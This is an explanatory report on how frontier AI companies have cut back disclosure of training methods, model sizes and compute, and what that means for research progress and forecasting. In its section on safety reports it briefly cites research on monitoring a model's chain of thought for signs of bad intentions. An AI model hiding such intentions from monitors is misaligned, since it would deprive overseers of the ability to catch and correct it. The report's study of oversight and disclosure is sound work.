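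OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 was a sharper break. Most of its roughly 100 pages cover test results and safety. OpenAI left out the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. Competition is the more convincing reason, at least for withholding the model's size, because a rival could use a parameter count to decide what is worth building, while someone who wants to misuse a model would gain little from it.

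OpenAI said it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Rivals therefore learned that scaling laws still held, but not how GPT-4 was trained. Two months after GPT-4's release, Google withheld the size of PaLM 2, though it had published the size of the first PaLM (540 billion parameters) a year earlier.

### Google DeepMind's publication rules

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal review of papers and was delaying some "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. According to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), the company wanted to keep competitors from benefiting from its research. Papers that revealed commercially valuable techniques or exposed weaknesses in Google's products had become especially hard to publish. DeepMind said that it remained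 committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to research.

The six-month delay only postpones publication, although open-weight models take about that long to catch up with the best closed ones. The stricter review may keep some papers from ever appearing. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said that DeepMind had held back studies in which Google's models did badly, and others that showed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. If DeepMind often withholds poor results for Google's models, the published papers will make those models look better than they are.

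Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes a current DeepMind researcher as saying, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now". This is one person's guess about a hypothetical case. The evidence for how the rules work comes from current and former staff, and unhappy researchers may be more willing to talk to journalists. Without a count of delayed and abandoned papers, nobody outside the company can tell how much the rules have reduced what it publishes.

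DeepMind might also publish less for reasons unrelated to the rules. Google has organised the lab more tightly around improving and selling Gemini, so fewer people are free to do open-ended research. In the year to July 2026, DeepMind moved most of the researchers behind AlphaFold2, its system for predicting protein structures, to Gemini or to other scientific work such as genomics and nuclear fusion. By August, 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 named authors had left the company, Nolan reports.

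In 2022, DeepMind accounted for 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers, behind only Meta and the rest of Google, according to figures from the startup Zeta Alpha cited by Sifted. Repeating the count for 2025 and 2026 would show whether DeepMind's influence on published research has fallen, but it couldn't separate the effect of the new rules from that of the shift to Gemini.

Other companies also seem to be withholding research they might once have shared, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*. This is a journalist's impression from January 2026 rather than a measurement.

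### Has the number of papers fallen?

Three studies have measured what share of AI research comes from companies, but they don't all count the same thing. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used a language model to read every paper from five leading AI conferences. They count a paper as industry-affiliated if at least one author works for a company. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, also used authors' affiliations, but they studied AI papers on arXiv, a site where researchers post their work before peer review.

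Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, searched instead for papers whose acknowledgments name a company as a funder.

| Study | Papers | What it counts | Industry's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coakley and colleagues | 56,800 from five conferences, 2014 to 2024 | authors' affiliations | peaked between 2018 and 2021, then declined |
| Gnewuch and Ruas | 49,800 from ten conferences, 1998 to 2022 | acknowledged funding | 4% in 2016, 11% in 2020, 9% in 2022 |
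| Maganur and Kejriwal | 127,000 preprints, 2021 to 2025 | authors' affiliations | about 35% in 2021 and 36% in 2025 |

The 9% and the 36% are compatible because a paper can count as industry work by affiliation but not by funding, or the reverse. If a university team thanks Google for a grant, the paper counts as industry-funded even though no Google employee worked on it. A paper written entirely by Google staff may not count as industry-funded, because it may not mention funding.

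Coakley and colleagues provide the best evidence of a decline, but the decline is in industry's share of papers. The five conferences published 6,616 papers in 2021 and 12,026 in 2024, so industry's share would have had to fall by almost half for its number of papers to fall. The researchers show the decline only in a chart, without figures, so it's hard to say whether it was that large.

The funding data end in 2022, so they don't show what happened after ChatGPT. They also leave out NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, because the researchers couldn't find it in their database. Gnewuch and Ruas warn that the drop after 2020 may not mean that companies became less involved in AI research, since they may have moved their papers to preprint sites or their own websites.

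The preprint data would capture some of that shift, but the estimated share of papers with at least one company author is nearly constant in the table. Among papers whose authors' affiliations are known, the share fell from 38% in 2021 to 35% in 2025. About a third of the papers had no clear affiliation, so Maganur and Kejriwal checked 50 of these by hand for each year. They found a company author on about 29% of the checked papers from 2021 and 38% of those from 2025. Applying these proportions to all the unclear papers gives the shares in the table. With samples of only 50, each share could be off by about 5 points, so a modest rise or fall is still possible.

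The number of papers posted by company staff alone rose from 729 in 2021 to 2,594 in 2025, almost exactly the same rate of growth as for papers written only by academics. This increase doesn't show that the frontier developers publish more, because all three studies combine thousands of companies. A bank or a car maker that starts an AI research team can make up for papers that OpenAI no longer writes.

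### Better papers about less sensitive work

The papers that companies still publish have become easier to check. Coakley and colleagues looked for seven kinds of information that help others repeat an experiment, such as code, data and the hardware used. The share of experimental papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. Academic papers used to be better documented than industry papers, but industry papers have led since 2018. Their lead is small, and over the whole period the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

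This improvement may result from companies publishing more selectively. Coakley and colleagues suggest that the remaining industry papers may be essentially academic work by people with academic backgrounds, with code that no longer gives the company a competitive edge. If a company stops publishing its most valuable methods but keeps publishing the rest with full code, its average paper becomes more open even though the company shares less of its research.

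The study also gives full credit for partial code, and it checks whether a paper mentions a link but not whether the link works. A developer could share complete code for a small experiment without revealing anything about how it trains its best model.

The 722 mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 show another problem with counting papers. They would add 722 to a count of company papers, and mathematicians can build on the results, but they don't explain how OpenAI trained the model that wrote them.

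### Model size and training compute

GPT-4's missing parameter count was unusual in 2023, but such omissions are now normal for leading models. Stanford HAI reports that companies built over 90% of notable AI models in 2025 and that the leading developers have stopped reporting parameter counts. The evidence for this decline is simpler than the evidence on papers, because anyone can check whether a company has published a particular number.

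The missing numbers distort the trends that outsiders can still see. Stanford HAI's data include only models with known sizes, and the largest of these have stayed at around a trillion parameters for three years, so models appear to have stopped growing. OLMo has 32 billion parameters, nearly 90 times fewer than Grok 4, which implies that Grok 4 has almost 3 trillion. Training compute has continued to rise over the same three years, and researchers can still estimate it independently, though less precisely than a developer could report it.

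### What the Transparency Index measures

The broadest measure of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers from Stanford and other universities score companies on 100 yes-or-no criteria. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025 (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). IBM scored 95 that year, the highest score so far, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

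The drop in the average score from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025 exaggerates how much companies changed. The 2025 index used revised criteria and added four companies: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI. These four averaged about 22, calculated from the published group averages. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so their addition explains roughly half of the drop. Several companies included in the 2024 average were also no longer in the index in 2025.

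The scores also depend on how the researchers gathered information. In 2023, they searched for information the companies had already made public. In 2024, the companies submitted their own reports, which on average revealed new information on more than 16 of the criteria. In 2025, six of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and Mistral, did not submit a report, so the researchers had to search for their information again. A company that doesn't submit a report may therefore lose points even if it publishes as much as before.

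The scores of individual companies are better evidence. Between 2024 and 2025, Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Mistral's fall may partly reflect its missing report, but Meta did submit one. Some companies also stopped disclosing information they had previously disclosed, which a change in criteria can't explain. In 2024, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported using 6×10^23 FLOP to train its model. In 2025, it did not disclose its training compute and still had one of the three highest scores.

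AI21 Labs could score well because the index includes much more than technical information. It also covers water use, working conditions for the people who produce training data, whistleblower protection and how customers use the model. By a rough count, only about a fifth of the criteria would help a rival build a better model or a forecaster estimate efficiency. These include the size of the model and its training data, the hardware and compute used, and the stages of training.

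Training data and training compute were among the areas where companies disclosed least. Only IBM described its training data well enough for others to reproduce it, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). The index therefore supports the view that technical disclosure is poor, but its average is a bad measure of how quickly disclosure has declined.

### Open weights at Meta, OpenAI and Chinese companies

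Meta was once the clearest example of a large American company that was open in several ways. In 2024, it released the weights of Llama 3.1 and a long paper on how it had trained the model. According to the paper, Meta used 15.6 trillion training tokens, close to the 16 trillion you get by applying the formula 6ND to Epoch AI's estimate of the training compute. Mark Zuckerberg also published a letter arguing that open models were good for Meta and the world.

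Meta became less open in 2025. It released Llama 4's weights in April without a technical report, and in July Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. Among the six companies the Transparency Index has scored every year, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025.

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can count its parameters and see how its layers fit together. But the weights don't show how much text the developer used, how it selected that text or how it ran reinforcement learning. Meta released the weights for Llama 4 but withheld much of what another developer would need to repeat the training.

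OpenAI became more open, but only with models weaker than its best. In August 2025, it released the two gpt-oss models, its first language models with open weights since GPT-2. It gave their parameter counts and said training the larger one took 2.1 million H100-hours. It published neither number for GPT-5, which came out the same week. A company loses less revenue by releasing a weaker model, because customers who need the best performance still have to pay.

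Chinese developers are the strongest exception to a general decline in openness. DeepSeek releases its weights and describes how its models compress long texts in enough detail for other companies to adopt the technique. Yet DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta averaged only 30 points in the 2025 index, because they share models that anyone can use but disclose little about their training data, customers or safety testing. Even DeepSeek's technical openness has limits, since the evidence from November 2026 that it had used Blackwell chips came from outside researchers who analysed its parameters.

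Uploads of open models to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, have tripled since 2023, according to Stanford HAI. This is a poor measure of how much the leading companies share, because one open model can lead to thousands of modified copies, and each counts as an upload.

### Safety reports

Safety is the one subject on which leading developers now routinely publish something about their best models. GPT-4's report left out almost everything about training but described tests for dangerous behavior, and most large developers have since published similar documents. They also publish safety research, such as a July 2025 paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organizations on how to monitor a model's chain of thought for signs of bad intentions. Such work is easier to share than a training method because adopting it doesn't make a rival a stronger competitor.

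The quality and timing of the reports vary. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published its safety report only weeks later. British lawmakers criticised the delay because Google had publicly promised to release such documents, and an AI governance expert told Fortune the report was "meager". That year, xAI disclosed nothing about the risks of its flagship model or what it did to reduce them, according to Stanford HAI.

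Even a detailed report can be hard to verify. Wan and colleagues found that companies often described their tests too briefly for others to repeat them, and that only some let outside evaluators test a model before its release. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, so readers can't tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorised answers.

Safety reports also have more legal support than any other kind of openness. California and the European Union have both passed laws that require developers of the most capable models to disclose information about risks. EU regulators can also ask a developer for a model's parameter count and training compute, but the company doesn't have to make either number public.

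## How less publication affects progress and forecasts

Laws in California and the EU cover safety information, but AI companies still decide whether to publish how they train their models. When they don't, other developers have to find the same methods on their own, and outsiders have to guess how much compute a model took.

### Why companies withhold their methods

Companies are publishing less mainly because of competition. In 2023, Google decided to let its researchers publish AI papers only after it had a chance to use the findings in its products. It did so partly because it worried that its earlier papers had helped OpenAI build ChatGPT, according to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*. Smaller companies make similar choices. Hemmadi (2024), in *Publish or profit*, reports that ServiceNow, which sells business software, is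 less likely to publish research on technology it is building into its products. When it does publish such research, it replaces its own data with public data.

Companies also worry about theft. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said that AI companies have "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" and that people trying to steal them may be succeeding. He was mainly worried about Chinese espionage.

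Security is hard to separate from competition as a reason for withholding research, because keeping a method from China also keeps it from American rivals. But a company that worried only about security could still share its methods with competitors it trusts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information about attempts to copy their models, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). There is no public sign that they also share training methods, which suggests that competition matters more.

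Leading AI companies may also gain less from publishing than most firms do. *Bread Upon the Waters* (Shvadron, 2025) examines why US companies published research between 1990 and 2012 even though rivals could copy it. Scientists like to publish, and some accept lower pay to do so. Companies can also use the results of outside researchers who build on their papers. Companies cited only 7% of their own papers directly in their patents, but another 33% indirectly, through outside research based on those papers.

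An AI company that can offer large pay packages and access to scarce chips has less need to attract researchers by letting them publish. About 70% of new AI PhDs already go straight into industry, according to a figure cited in *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025). Few academics could build on a method that only shows a benefit in a very large training run. The points about recruitment and academic research are inferences, since Shvadron didn't study today's AI companies, and some of his results suggest the opposite. He found that companies whose papers inspired more outside research kept more of their researchers, and that the benefits of that research were larger in young fields.

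### What a secret method is worth when chips are short

If a developer with 100,000 H100s finds a method that cuts the compute it needs by two-thirds, its chips can do the work of 300,000. A rival without the method would have to rent 200,000 more chips to keep up. That would have cost $3.0 billion a year at the October 2025 contract price of $1.70 per chip-hour, and $4.7 billion a year later, when the price was about $2.70. The shortage made the secret method almost 60% more valuable. If suppliers are sold out, the rival may not be able to get the chips at any price.

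If a developer publishes a method for using fewer chips, it loses its advantage over rivals. It would benefit from lower chip rents if total demand for chips fell, but Amodei's figures suggest that it wouldn't. He estimated in 2025 that the cost of a given level of AI capability was falling about fourfold a year, while spending rose about tenfold because customers wanted better models.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) is the best attempt to measure the value of such secrets. It compares the training compute of 809 models with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and estimates how much each developer got out of its compute. Microsoft got 61 times as much as a typical small developer, and DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much. But at the frontier, compute explained 80 to 90% of performance. Secret methods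 therefore seem to help more with improving small models than with building the best one.

"Secret sauce" in this study covers anything that makes one developer consistently more efficient, including better data, skilled engineering and training on another model's output. The results are also least certain for some of the most secretive companies. OpenAI's advantage is estimated at about 10-fold, but the range within one standard error is 1.4- to 79-fold. The data end in March 2025 and leave out reasoning models, so they don't cover many of the methods that companies now guard most closely.

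### Repeated work, late corrections and excluded academics

Nobody has measured how much secrecy slows AI progress as a whole. The most common argument that it does is that companies waste compute rediscovering each other's methods. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on research compute other than final training runs. The share spent rediscovering what rivals already knew is unknown, but if it were a tenth, for example, secrecy would have cost OpenAI $450 million that year. Some repetition is useful, though, because a second team may find a better method or show that the first team was wrong.

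Secrecy can also delay the discovery of mistakes. According to its published figures, GPT-3 was trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter. After DeepMind found that about 20 was better, anyone could see that GPT-3 was too large for its training text. Outsiders can't check GPT-5 in this way because OpenAI hasn't published the equivalent figures. If OpenAI has made a similar mistake, its own staff have to find it. Again, this example shows how the harm could occur but not how often it does.

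University researchers lose access to the best methods as well as the best hardware. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that researchers at poorer universities often have to work with older models or restricted free versions. In Houssard's sample of about 9,000 AI papers, teams that combined academics and company researchers had more success with both their papers and their code than purely academic teams did. Access to a company's knowledge may explain this, but companies may also choose to work with the strongest academics.

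Sara Hooker, who ran the research arm of the AI company Cohere, told Hemmadi that secrecy had already held back some open models. In 2024, open models that handled only text were fairly close to the best closed ones, but those that also handled images were much further behind. Companies had developed text-only models while they still published freely, and models that handle images after they had become more secretive. This is some evidence for Hooker's claim, but models that handle images may also be harder to copy for other reasons, such as a lack of good training data.

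### Do companies invest more if they can keep the gains?

The main argument for secrecy is that a company will spend more on research if its rivals can't use the results for free. A theoretical model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) supports this. In the model, if every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow down to the pace they would choose under a common rule. They would also slow down because each would bear all of the added risk from its own research. The model treats slower research as potentially desirable because research can cause a catastrophe.

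Real companies don't always behave this way. DeepSeek has continued to invest while publishing its methods, and Shvadron found that companies invested more in science after outsiders built on their papers. No study has compared how much AI companies would invest with and without secrecy.

In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) found that long-term US interest rates fell by about 0.1 percentage points around releases of closed models and rose by about the same amount around releases of open-weight models. Investors may expect open models to lead more companies to borrow for AI projects, but other news around the same dates could also explain the difference.

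### How ideas spread without papers

Researchers take what they know with them when they change jobs. In summer 2026, Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, and Apple is suing the company for allegedly extracting confidential information from job candidates. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) estimates that productivity gains from AI staff changing employers are two to three times as large as those from other IT staff changing employers. The estimate doesn't measure how many training secrets moved with the AI staff.

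Rivals can also learn from a company's products by training on their output, as Anthropic says Chinese developers have done with Claude. Open weights spread ideas too, sometimes without the developer's consent. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers. Someone leaked them a week later, and other developers soon built many variants.

Mertens and colleagues measured how much all developers improved together, however those improvements reached them. By late 2024, a typical developer needed only about a seventh of the compute it would have needed in early 2023 for the same score. All of this gain came before the middle of 2024, and they estimate no further improvement over the following nine months. Secrecy could explain this by slowing the spread of ideas, but so could chance or the omission of reasoning models, where much of the progress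 was happening by then.

### Will companies keep their best research models to themselves?

A company can withhold a whole model as well as a method. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked researchers whether companies would release models that can substantially speed up AI research. They invited 182 people and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who agreed. They found seven of the 25 through publications, eight through conference workshops and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier developers, and nine were academics. People who already worry about this subject may have been more willing to take part, so the results don't show what AI researchers in general think.

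Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models internal and four expected companies to release them. The other six thought it would depend on things such as the company's culture or government intervention.

According to the paper's abstract, 17 of all 25 participants expected companies or governments to reserve more of these models for their own use. This is a weaker prediction, because a company can keep more models internal and still release some. Field and colleagues don't explain the count of 17. Adding all six people with mixed views to the ten makes only 16, so at least one other person must have given an unclear answer or expected public release. The count of ten is easier to interpret, though it also depends on judgement, since the researchers used Claude to sort the answers.

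Competition was the most common reason for expecting secrecy, raised in 12 interviews. Another, raised in ten, was that compute is limited and chips serving customers can't be used for research at the same time. One participant guessed that $100,000 of compute might do research worth $1 million in salaries. If that guess is right, internal use would be worth $10 per dollar of compute, more than the nearly $7 that Anthropic earned from paying customers.

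But companies also need revenue and investors, which participants in ten interviews cited as a reason to release models. One participant expected companies to keep their largest model to themselves and sell smaller ones trained on its output. OpenAI, for example, held back the model that wrote its 722 mathematics manuscripts.

### Estimating compute that companies don't disclose

Forecasters need to know a model's training compute to separate the effect of more chips from that of better methods. Most leading developers don't publish the figures that the formula 6ND requires, so outsiders have to start from the hardware:

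$$C = n \cdot s \cdot u \cdot t$$

Here n is the number of chips in the run, s is each chip's peak speed, u is utilisation and t is the length of the run in seconds. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* collects data such as companies' revenue, staff and total compute, and keeps a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI. These data help estimate how much compute a company has, but not how much of it went into one model.

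The example below shows how the errors combine. Epoch AI's estimates of a site's power are often wrong by about a third, so the number of chips in the example ranges from about a third below 100,000 to about a third above it. The other ranges are invented.

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| H100s at the site | 67,000 | 133,000 |
| Share of them used for the run | 50% | 100% |
| Length of the run | 60 days | 120 days |
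| Utilisation | 30% | 50% |
| Training compute | 5×10^25 FLOP | 7×10^26 FLOP |

The high estimate is 13 times the low one. The four inputs are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, so a more typical error would be about a factor of two either way.

Published figures can disagree by even more. Mertens and colleagues had to rely on an outside website's estimates for large closed models, and their figure for GPT-4.5 is about 4×10^27 FLOP. Ord thinks GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much pre-training compute as its predecessor. If that predecessor used about as much as GPT-4, the total would be about 2×10^26 FLOP, a twentieth of the other figure. Under the same scaling relationship, extra compute explains more than the whole improvement from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 if the higher figure is used, but about three quarters of it if the lower one is. Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis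 without the website's estimates, and compute was still the main driver of frontier performance.

Errors of this size make it hard to predict how much a chip shortage would slow progress. Suppose a new model matches one from the year before with an estimated third of the compute. If each compute estimate could be off by a factor of two, the true efficiency gain could plausibly be from 1.2- to 7.5-fold. If compute growth then dropped from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year and methods kept improving at the same rate, progress would slow by 39% with the 1.2-fold gain and by 19% with the 7.5-fold gain.

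Forecasters can misjudge AI progress because of unreleased models, even when they estimate compute correctly. If companies always released models two months after finishing them, outsiders would see the true rate of progress two months late. But if that delay grew to eight months over a year, the models released that year would show only six months of progress. Outsiders would think the rate of progress had halved, even though research inside the companies was moving as fast as before.
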